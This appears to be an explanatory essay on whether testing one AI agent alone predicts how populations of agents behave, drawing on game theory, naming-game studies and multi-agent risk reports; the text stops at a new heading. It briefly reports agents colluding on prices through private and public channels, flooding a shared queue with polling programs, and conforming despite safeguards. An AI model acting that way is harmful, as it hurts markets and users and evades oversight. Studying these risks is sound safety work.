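# Does testing one AI agent alone predict how a population of agents will behave?

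## What it means to test an agent alone and to study a population

A single-agent evaluation tests one AI agent with no other agent present and no record of what other agents did. Developers rely on these tests when deciding whether to release a model. But they and their customers are deploying agents in shared codebases and markets, where each agent's actions affect what the others observe. A set of agents linked in this way is a population, and it may not behave as the tests suggest, even if each agent was well tested.

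An agent is any system that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. Most agents now in use consist of a large language model (a neural network trained on text) and software that connects it to tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how such an agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Much of the earlier research used far smaller networks that learned a single game from scratch, but these also observe and act in a repeating cycle.

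### One agent at a time

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from September, is a fair specimen of current practice. Before release Anthropic measured how often the model gave harmless answers to harmful requests, how it behaved as a coding agent, and whether it followed malicious instructions planted in its working material. Without the extra safeguards of the commercial product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the agent comparison. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models from outside the companies, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. These findings belong to one model at a time, in situations that the testers chose. (The person or script that writes the requests counts as part of the test, not as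 another agent.)

Laboratories also test teams of agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a section on multi-agent work, with team versions of a browsing benchmark and a programming benchmark. The section is part of the capability evaluations, so its scores measure how much a team gets done more than how its members treat one another.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives an example of how the presence of other agents can change an outcome. Agents had to get jobs through a queue on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A lone agent polling the same way would presumably have got its job done without causing trouble. Copies of one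 model are especially prone to such congestion because they tend to act alike. In another experiment, 30 agents started work at the same moment, and 18 of them gave a branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

### Policies, histories and Markov games

An agent's history, h, is everything it has observed and done so far. For a language model, this is roughly the text in its context, including any record of earlier turns. The agent's policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after each history h. A policy covers all possible histories, most of which never come up in testing.

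The standard model of several agents acting in one world is the Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name of stochastic game. It has four parts:

- a set of states s, each a full description of the world at one moment;
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ;
- for each agent i, a reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), a number that depends on the state and on what all n agents do;
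- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), the probability that the next state is s′ given the present state and everyone's actions.

In each round, every agent draws an action from its policy, the transition rule produces a new state, and each agent collects its own reward and observes some or all of what happened. The next state depends only on the present state and actions, which is what "Markov" refers to. Histories are still useful to the agents, because they may see only part of the state and can learn something about the others from past rounds. With n = 1, the game is a Markov decision process, the usual model of a single agent's task.

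In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. For a lone agent this is comparatively safe, because the transition rule stays put and yesterday's experience remains good evidence. Once other learners join, agent i no longer faces T itself. It faces T averaged over whatever the others currently do:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) × (probability that the others choose the remaining actions),

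where the sum runs over all combinations of the others' actions. Each time the others update their policies that probability shifts, and Tᵢ shifts with it, although no rule of the game has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. An action that paid yesterday may lose today, and the agent's own learning does the same to everyone else. Two walkers who bump on a narrow path, and then both step to the same side, have the difficulty in miniature.

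### The question in formal terms

Let B be some behaviour of interest, say skipping a safety check that the task requires. Let D₁(h) be the probability that history h arises in a test of the agent alone, and Dₙ(h) the probability that it arises for an agent in a population of n. Then, summing over all histories,

rate of B alone = Σ D₁(h) π(B | h)

rate of B in the population = Σ Dₙ(h) π(B | h).

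The policy is the same in both lines and only the histories differ. D₁ gives zero weight to every history in which another agent did something, so the isolated test leaves out most of the histories the policy encounters in a population.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent skips the check 2 per cent of the time when it has seen no other agents, and 50 per cent of the time once it has seen another agent skip it. Testing the agent alone gives a rate of 2 per cent. If 40 per cent of histories in the population include such a sighting, the rate there is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 50, or about 21 per cent. The 40 per cent itself depends on how the agents behave, because more skipping leads to more sightings, which lead to more skipping.

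People who expect isolated tests to carry over to populations assume that π(B | h) hardly changes when other agents appear in h. Those who insist on testing whole populations think that it may change a lot, and that the only way to know Dₙ is to run the population. A middle course is to measure how one agent responds to what others do and compute the group's behaviour from that. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) points out that researchers can often read the structure of a simulated society from its code, but have to measure the responses of language-model agents directly.

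### Why identical agents can settle on different outcomes

Which side of the road to drive on is the usual example. Suppose a driver scores 1 when they and an oncoming driver both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. If everyone keeps to the same side, nobody gains by switching. Game theorists call a situation in which no agent gains by changing only its own action a Nash equilibrium, and this game has more than one. An even split is also a balance, but an unstable one, because once slightly more than half keep left, keeping left scores higher on average and the rest have reason to switch. Nothing about the drivers or the road determines which side wins. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites this case and notes that each country's choice depended on historical precedent.

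Now suppose that one such driver, tested alone on an empty road, keeps left half the time. Suppose also that half of all populations of these drivers end up on the left and half on the right. Averaged over populations, the rate of driving left is 50 per cent, the same as in the isolated test. That rate is useless as a forecast for any one country, because it would imply that half of all encounters there end in a collision. A correct average rate can leave out how the agents' choices depend on one another.

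Language models can settle on different outcomes in much the same way. In a 2025 naming game run by Ashery and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge re-examine, 24 agents met in random pairs and each picked a name from a pool of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and no prompt mentioned a wider population. The groups reliably converged on a shared name, which differed between runs. The outcome varied less freely than in the case of the road, because the groups leaned towards particular names in a way that individual agents did not.

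Interaction does not always leave the outcome this open. Anagnou and Salge contrast conventions with the race for speed among high-frequency traders, where the fastest firm takes the profit. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. A test of one firm without competitors would not reveal this race, because that firm has no reason to pay for speed. But every market of this design moves toward the same limit, so the group outcome is much easier to forecast than which side of the road people will drive on.

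### Conventions, norms and social dilemmas

A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting, which each member of a group follows because the others do. It needs little policing because anyone who breaks it, such as a driver on the wrong side of the road, is among the first to suffer. A social norm is a shared pattern of behaviour maintained by expectations and by approval or punishment, and it often requires individuals to do something they would rather not do. A sanction is a penalty or reward that one agent gives another for what it did.

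Anagnou and Salge use a broader definition, which counts a regularity as a norm if agents maintain it by affecting something the others have at stake, and if similar communities could have settled on a different one. The naming game qualifies. To test whether agents maintain a pattern, they propose removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and seeing whether the pattern disappears. This test is useful under either definition. For example, animals in a dry landscape that all drink at one water source would keep doing so, which shows that rewards and punishments don't maintain the pattern.

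Norms are most needed in a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. The best-known two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

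Defecting pays more whatever the other player does: 5 against 3 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each where they could have had 3. (When many agents draw on one shared stock, the same structure gives the problem of common-pool resources.)

Suppose a cooperator always fines a defector 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. Defecting against another defector still yields 1, more than the 0 for cooperating, because defectors impose no fine. The game now has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Anagnou and Salge credit the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri with the point that norms can turn a dilemma into a coordination game. They take a less comfortable point from Boyd and Richerson, that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences.

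In a 2020 experiment that Anagnou and Salge discuss, Calvano and colleagues had reinforcement-learning algorithms repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms came to keep prices above the competitive level and responded to any departure from those prices with a short price war. The final prices varied across 1,000 runs with the same parameters.

### Two ways to study a population

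Multi-agent reinforcement learning uses rewards to train several agents at once, so each learns while the others change. The training alters the weights, the numbers inside a network that determine its policy. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 neural agents trained through interaction and formed conventions over an average of 100,000 interactions per agent, or 50 million in total for the largest group. Their average success in communicating fell only from about 99 to 96 per cent as the population grew.

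Social simulation builds a society of agents, now often language models, and runs it to see what patterns form. The models' weights usually stay fixed, but their behaviour can still change. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), for instance, the agents change only through their prompts, the interaction histories they retain and the randomness of sampling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for learning at the time of use, when new text in a trained model's context changes what it does.

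Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a method between the two. They prompt a model to write a strategy in ordinary language and then translate it into code. Hundreds of these programs play social dilemmas, and successful strategies spread by imitation. A developer can inspect the strategies before deploying anything.

The choice of method affects what an isolated test can predict. If the weights are fixed, the two formulas above apply unchanged, because the policy is the same in both and only the histories differ. If the agents keep training together, the population also changes the policy, so a test run before that training measures the old policy. In simulations, the experimenter commonly writes the payoffs into the prompt. Anagnou and Salge object that the outcomes then follow largely from the payoffs and reveal little about what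 the models would treat as important without them.

### Three meanings of "predict"

A test of models in isolation can predict how they will rank in a group even when it doesn't predict how often each will misbehave. If two models cheat in 1 and 3 per cent of tasks alone, and in 40 and 70 per cent in a group, a buyer who relied on the isolated test still picked the better one. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, separate such rankings, which people use to choose a model, from other purposes of evaluation. But rankings are fragile too. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Voelcker and colleagues in which standard learning algorithms ranked differently on two supposedly equivalent versions of a task, without any change in which other agents were present.

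In an experiment by Anthropic, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with the decisive facts divided among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of episodes, and groups of the other models in 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent holding all the facts scored near 100 per cent, so the solo scores were almost no use for predicting which models would do better in groups. The solo agent did have an easier task, because it didn't need to get facts from other agents.

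A test must meet a stricter standard to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. El Filali and Bedar describe evaluation as testing whether failures happen, how frequently and under which conditions. An operator who has to budget for incidents needs to know the frequency. In the invented example of the skipped safety check, the isolated test's estimate was off by a factor of ten. An accurate estimate requires knowing both how the policy responds to other agents and the weights Dₙ, and an isolated test measures neither.

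Finally, a test may show that a failure is possible. One clear instance is enough, such as an agent deleting the wrong files when it runs alone. A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence. Cherep and colleagues take from animal research the lesson that failing to detect a capacity does not establish its absence. A failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in 300. More runs would make it easier to detect, but no number of solo runs will reveal a behaviour that requires more than one agent, such as collusion. Anthropic placed between three and eight profit-maximising agents in a pricing game, and those with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny by using the public listings.

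## The case that tests of a single agent carry over

Most developers act as though tests of a single agent carry over to groups, but few people have argued in print that they do. The system cards described above consist mainly of solo results. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, noted that research on bias in language models had concentrated on exchanges between one model and one person. The case for relying on solo results therefore has to come from research done for other purposes.

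The argument for single-agent testing is that a model takes its skills and habits with it into a group. A careful defender would grant that groups sometimes do unexpected things, but would say that a tester could have found the cause by showing one agent the right input.

### The same input, the same response

Other agents can affect a language model with fixed weights only through its input. The probabilities of its next action, π(a | h), depend on the history h in its context, not on whether another agent, a person or a tester wrote that text. So a tester could reproduce any group effect by giving a single agent the histories that the group's members saw, one at a time.

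*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) turns this into a small theorem about workflows, in which several agents pass a task among themselves. The agents all run on one model and differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the sequence. If a single copy of the model plays every part instead, at each step it receives the next agent's instructions and the history that agent would have seen, then writes the next message with the same sampling settings. Both set-ups start from the same history and draw from the same distribution at every step, so by induction they have the same distribution over complete transcripts.

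The proof assumes that tools give the same result for the same input, that the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tool outputs, and that sampling is either deterministic or uses shared randomness. The sampling condition is stricter than necessary, since independent sampling is enough if only the distributions have to match. The condition on tools is probably the hardest to meet in practice. In Anthropic's overloaded queue, whether a request got through depended on what the other agents' programs had sent at about the same moment, and one copy of the model taking turns would have trouble reproducing that.

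In experiments with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, one agent playing all the parts scored about as well as separate agents. On one automatically designed workflow, the single agent solved 91.1 per cent of a set of programming problems and separate agents solved 90.1 per cent. On questions that require facts from several documents, the single agent scored lower, at 68.4 against 72.1. With another model, Qwen-3 8B, the single agent solved 90.5 per cent of the programming problems and the separate agents 86.8. An exact replay would have left no gap beyond chance, but the single agent kept one running conversation, so it saw messages that a separate agent might not have seen. What each agent sees can therefore affect the results even when every agent is the same model.

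Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, found that DeepSeek's model and Claude each gave a number about the same weight whether or not it was presented as a neighbouring agent's opinion. The number was on an opinion scale from 0 to 100. For each point the number rose, the answer from DeepSeek's model rose by 0.47 points when it was attributed to a neighbour and by 0.50 when it was not. For Claude, the figures were 0.11 and 0.09. A large difference would not have refuted the same-input argument, because the label is part of the input, but testers would then have had to imitate the presence of other agents more exactly.

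The argument is weak because it assumes that someone already has the histories. It gives a tester no way to know them in advance, and there may be too many to try. In the naming game, an agent that remembers five rounds and chooses between two names can have 4⁵ = 1,024 different full memories, since each round has four combinations of its own choice and its partner's. A tester could try all of these, but with ten names the number rises to 100⁵, or ten billion, and a coding agent's context holds far more than five pairs of names. The argument is a good reason to show single agents a record of what others did, but it doesn't justify the usual single-agent evaluation, which leaves such records out.

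### Skills and dispositions in company

A more practical defence is that other agents rarely change the results much, because a capable model remains capable in a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) provide the largest body of evidence in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks in five arrangements: a single agent, several agents working separately, a team under a coordinating agent, a team of equals that debate, and a team with both a coordinator and direct exchanges between members. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, keeping prompts, tools and computing budgets the same throughout.

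Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the success rate from 19 measured quantities, put on a common scale. The single agent's score had the largest coefficient, 0.250 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.102 to 0.397). It also held up best when they accounted for the similarity of results on the same benchmark. So solo skill carries over to some extent. But the interaction between the solo score and the number of agents had a coefficient of −0.236, so a high solo score adds less to the predicted success rate as the team grows.

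The solo score did little to improve predictions. Kim and colleagues fitted the regression to part of the data, predicted the rest, and reported R², the share of the variation in success rates that the predictions account for. A version of the regression with the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, and measures of coordination had an R² of 0.363, which fell to 0.358 when the solo score was added. The full regression reached 0.373, or 0.413 when each model's average solo score across the six benchmarks replaced the general index of ability. That still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Even these figures may overstate how much the solo score helps, because 52 of the 260 combinations were single agents, for which the solo score is presumably the number the regression has to predict.

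The averages for each benchmark show why forecasting is so hard.

| Task | Single agent, % success | Team with a coordinator, % success |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 |

Across these six pairs the correlation is only about 0.3. On four of the tasks the team scored close to the single agent or somewhat below it, so a solo test would have been a fair guide. The other two, financial analysis and crafting objects in Minecraft, swapped places in the ranking. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used up their budget on messages about those steps. Agents working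 separately did even worse at crafting, scoring 17.0 per cent.

Solo scores were more useful for deciding whether to form a team. Where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, adding agents tended to lower the score. Deciding by this threshold gave the right answer for 94 per cent of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. The full regression also picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations held back from the fitting, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. These figures all concern task success, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether agents followed rules or behaved safely.

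The link looks much tighter when the comparison is between models in one kind of situation. In a simulation by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, five agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. They harvest it every month, talk between harvests, and lose it for good if they take too much. Piatti and colleagues also gave each model four written tests, of 150 problems each, without any group. They then compared the test scores with the number of months that groups of the same model kept the resource alive:

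- choosing a sustainable harvest alone: R² = 0.92;
- working out the sustainable limit from a belief about what the others will take: 0.82;
- working out the limit when told that everyone takes the same amount: 0.76;
- understanding the rules of the simulation: 0.69.

The R² of 0.92 is the best evidence I know of that a solo test can rank models by how well their groups will do.

However, eight of the 13 models in the main results lost the resource in less than two months on average, so the fit depends largely on the other five. All of them date from 2024 or earlier.

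Someone relying on the solo test would have picked the best model but underestimated how often groups of it would succeed. Alone, no model chose a sustainable harvest more than 30 per cent of the time. Yet groups of GPT-4o, the best performer, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. Piatti and colleagues attribute the difference to conversation, in which the agents often agreed on a limit.

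Safety testers care about agents' dispositions as well as their skills. Some evidence on dispositions comes from Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports "strong individual inertia" there. Agents adapted very little to those they dealt with, and they developed neither mutual influence nor consensus. This favors solo testing. But *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents on the same network for a month, found that their behavior matched their declared personas only weakly, and that the match worsened as they interacted more. They also posted more after a post had attracted many upvotes.

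The two findings are compatible, because an agent may respond little to any one partner and still respond to approval from the group. The drift from declared personas is more worrying for a tester, because a persona is roughly what an operator writes down and checks before deployment. Neither study compared the agents with the same agents tested alone, so the inertia shows only that they changed little once they were in a group.

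### What the models already knew

Group behaviour that looks new may also come from the models' training. If so, it was present before the agents interacted, and a tester could look for it in a single agent. The dispute over this has centred on a naming-game study that Flint Ashery and colleagues published in 2025.

The agents meet in random pairs and score points for choosing the same name. Before each choice, an agent receives the rules, the list of names in random order, and a memory of what it and its partners chose in recent interactions, along with the points it got. Both agents then choose at once, and the result goes into both memories, pushing out the oldest entry. An agent's memory is empty in its first interaction, so its first choice reveals any preference of its own.

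For three of the four models, groups of 24 agents choosing among ten names had settled on one by the fifteenth population-wide round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose any letter of the alphabet. With the whole alphabet, lone Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A, as did the groups, so a solo test would have predicted the outcome.

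Flint Ashery and colleagues then cut the list to two letters, Q and M, between which lone agents showed no significant preference. They also tested how firmly groups held to a convention by starting groups in full agreement on one letter and adding committed agents, which always played the other letter.

| Model | Lone first choices for M | Runs ending on M (of 40) | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
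|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Llama 3 agents tested alone chose M slightly less than half the time, but every group of them ended on M. The result for Claude is weaker, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve. The share of committed agents needed to change a group's choice ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, which is a majority. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started out agreeing on Q abandoned it without any committed agents.

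The bias of Llama 3.1 groups comes from small asymmetries in how an agent responds to its memories. After one interaction, agents kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time if it had matched and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it had not. If they had always followed this rule, no mixed group could have reached agreement, because whenever Q met M, both agents would have switched, leaving the number of agents on each letter unchanged. Agreement therefore has to come from exceptions, and these favoured M. An agent that had failed twice switched to M 84.8 per cent of the time if it had just played Q against M, but switched to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time if it had just played M against Q. By the third interaction, 56.3 per cent of choices were for M, and as more agents chose M, those choices matched more often.

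A tester could have found these asymmetries in one agent by giving it the right memories, as the same-input argument implies. But knowing only some of the responses is not enough to predict the winner. In the second interaction, choices still leaned very slightly towards Q, and Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a forecast based on those choices would have been wrong. A forecast must also account for how often each memory comes up as the game goes on.

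Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged in these groups. One of their objections is that when two agents match, the simulation's code cuts each agent's stored list of words down to the matching word, which makes later matches on that word more likely. They conclude that convergence is close to automatic.

Their other objection is that the models may have read about such games in training. They gave 14 models the description of the game, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted convergence. On this view, agents that appear to invent a convention may be repeating published findings about people in such games, and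 the experiment cannot distinguish invention from repetition. Disguising the names would not help, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game. They add that the rule treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why groups favour one of them. This seems right, but it leaves open how much the rule helps groups converge in the first place.

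To test whether the agents were repeating a script from their training data, the researchers asked eight models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every answer was one player. The models advised sticking with the first name that works, which suits a game with one partner. In a population, that advice would hinder agreement because different pairs would settle on different names, so the agents must have done something other than follow it. The results with committed minorities are further evidence against a memorised script, because an agent that simply stuck to a successful convention would not have given it up when a few others played something else. The favoured names and the strength of the bias also differ from model to model, which general knowledge of coordination games would not explain.

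The reply is convincing about the bias but less so about convergence. A model that knows how coordination games work could well use that knowledge to reach agreement, even if it believes it has only one partner. But that knowledge wouldn't explain why groups of Llama 3 agents prefer M to Q. The fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant doesn't seem to be responsible for the bias either. In a version of Llama 3.1 without this fine-tuning, a lean of 50.6 per cent towards one of two random strings grew to 63.0 per cent by the second interaction.

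Barrie and Törnberg dispute that the conventions emerged, but they do not defend testing the safety of agents one at a time. Their interviews give that practice only modest support. Models questioned alone could often predict that players would agree, but this did not indicate which name they would agree on. If the players had been choosing between a safe procedure and a dangerous one, an operator would have needed to know which one they would choose.

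### When a group returns to the model's own answer

Yang offers a way to measure how far a group's final opinion comes from the model's own prior, meaning the answer it gives when asked alone. Suppose that each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 100. In every round it moves to a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions (weight γ), the opinion it started with (weight 1 − γ − η) and the prior p (weight η). If all agents have equal influence overall, the group's mean opinion settles at a value m* that satisfies

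m* = γm* + (1 − γ − η)m₀ + ηp,

where m₀ is the mean at the start. Solving for m* gives

m* = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, with κ = η / (1 − γ).

The diagnostic is to run the group from several starting means and fit a line to the final means plotted against the starting means. Its slope is 1 − κ. A slope near 1 means the agents average the opinions they were given, and a slope near 0 means they end up at the model's prior wherever they began. Yang also reports the bias, which is the average shift from the starting mean to the final one.

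Yang ran this on six claims with models from DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and genetically modified food, groups of all four models averaged their opinions, and the mean shifted by no more than 1.5 points. On two settled facts, the mean shifted further for three of the four models. Groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents moved about 46 points towards rejecting the claim that the Earth is flat, and DeepSeek groups moved 18. On the claim that vaccines are harmful, the shifts were 28 points for Claude, 27 for GPT-5.5 and 6.5 for DeepSeek. Gemini groups moved by less than half a point on either claim, so a Gemini group that started out believing the Earth is flat largely kept that belief.

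Claude's solo answer about the flat Earth predicted the groups' answer almost exactly. When asked alone, Claude rated its agreement at about 2. The groups started at 48 on average and the slope was −0.07, so κ was about 1 and the formula predicts a shift of 2 − 48 = −46. The measured shift was −46.2.

A flat Earth is at the end of the scale, where opinions can move in only one direction, which might have produced the effect. Yang therefore repeated the test with facts whose true values are further from the ends: the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71), of the human body that is water (60) and of the air that is oxygen (21). If a group is drawn to the prior, its opinions should rise when they start below it and fall when they start above it. The table gives the slopes.

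| Model | Water on Earth | Water in the body | Oxygen in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups returned to the prior on all three facts, while Gemini groups mostly stayed where they had started. Yang used only six to ten agents per group and ran each of these cases only three times, but many of the differences are too large for that to matter much.

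Yang uses these results to reinterpret a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues, who found that groups of language-model agents tend towards accurate beliefs and attributed this to a built-in bias towards accuracy. Yang argues that this explanation conflates two processes, averaging on debatable claims and returning to the prior on settled ones, and that only some models return to the prior. Yang's figures come from new runs with 2026 models, so they are stronger evidence that the effect is not universal than evidence of what happened in the original groups.

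Yang calls averaging genuine and the return to the prior an artifact. The return to the prior lets a solo test predict the group, because the group ends up where the lone agent was. A solo test can also predict the result of averaging if the agents start from the opinions they would give alone. In that case m₀ = p, and the formula gives m* = p for any κ, so a solo test would predict the group's mean opinion in every model in the table.

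This fails when something else sets the starting opinions, such as a user's instructions or a misleading document. Yang assigned them, which is why the Gemini groups could end up so far from the truth. It also fails when agents don't simply average their opinions, and Yang's measurements of influence suggest that they don't when they argue in free text. In the naming game, averaging would have kept groups of Llama 3 agents at about half Q and half M, as the solo test implied, but all 40 of them ended on M.

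## The case that populations have to be tested as populations

Sociologists have long known that people, too, can do things in a group that few of them would do alone. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives a simple model of how this happens. Each person chooses between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out. A person's threshold is the number of others they need to see join before they do.

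### One threshold in a hundred

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else joins.

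| | First crowd | Second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Average threshold | 49.50 | 49.51 |
| People who would riot alone | 1 | 1 |
| People who end up rioting | 100 | 1 |

A single-agent evaluation corresponds to the middle row. It gives the same result for both crowds, which is right for the second but badly wrong for the first. The average threshold is no better for predicting how each crowd will behave.

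The full list of thresholds does predict both outcomes. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, with thresholds also written as shares. At the next step everyone whose threshold has been reached is rioting, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The example therefore counts against averages and solo rates, but not against all data about individuals. A tester who knew how each person responds to others could work out the result without ever assembling the crowd.

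The list of thresholds has to be accurate, though. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the number of rioters increases gradually to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumps to nearly 100. Chance has a similar effect when crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common. Just over half of these crowds produce one rioter or none, because either nobody has threshold 0 (37 per cent of crowds) or one person does but nobody has threshold 1 (14 per cent).

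A crowd's behavior also depends on who watches whom. Granovetter ran simulations in which people gave more weight to their friends than to strangers. In most of the settings he tried, the most common result in the first crowd fell from 100 rioters to one.

Real people do not follow a threshold exactly, and neither do language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the sharp threshold with a probability of joining that rises smoothly around it. They simulated crowds of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at the critical point. With sharp thresholds, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, but not in the rest. With an average error of 3 per cent in individual decisions, every crowd reached a full riot within about 25 steps, because people who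 joined by mistake filled gaps between thresholds that would have stopped the riot from spreading. The effect was much weaker in groups of ten.

So a little randomness in individuals can make a group easier to forecast, which somewhat eases the worry that each new population will behave differently. It doesn't make testing one individual alone more predictive, because only about 2 per cent of people in these crowds have a threshold of zero or less, meaning they would act when no one else has.

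### Why safe agents may not make a safe system

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguishes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude.

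Conflict between agents is the strongest reason to test populations, because it can arise without a fault in any agent. Suppose two agents each serve their own user faithfully, and the users want incompatible things. Making either agent more faithful will not remove the conflict and could make it worse. Testing either agent alone would reveal no fault, and in a sense that result would be correct.

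Hammond and colleagues also argue that errors which are tolerable in one agent can compound in a network. Some of this compounding can be calculated from the error rate of one agent tested alone. If each agent in a chain of 50 independently introduces an error 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The solo rate is insufficient only when one agent's error changes how often the next agent errs.

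Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, give reasons to think that populations of language models have to be tested as populations. One model's output becomes the next model's input, so over many rounds a biased summary can become a shared belief. They expect the danger to depend on how densely the agents are connected, how well outsiders can follow their reasoning, and how far their goals drift apart. Adding agents as supervisors may not help much, because a supervisor built on a similar model can have the same blind spots.

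Bisconti and colleagues define an emergent systemic risk as a collective property that reduces safety, arises from interaction and cannot be observed in evaluations of a single model. Solo tests therefore miss such risks by definition. It is still unclear how many real failures meet this definition, and Bisconti and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and leave experiments to future work.

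*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that groups of agents came to conform and to coordinate in ways that resembled collusion, without being instructed to, and that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent this. The most useful experiments for this question test the same agents alone and in a group. These comparisons are easy to spoil, because if the group also receives different information, instructions or incentives, any of these could explain a difference in behavior.

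### Moral judgements in groups of six

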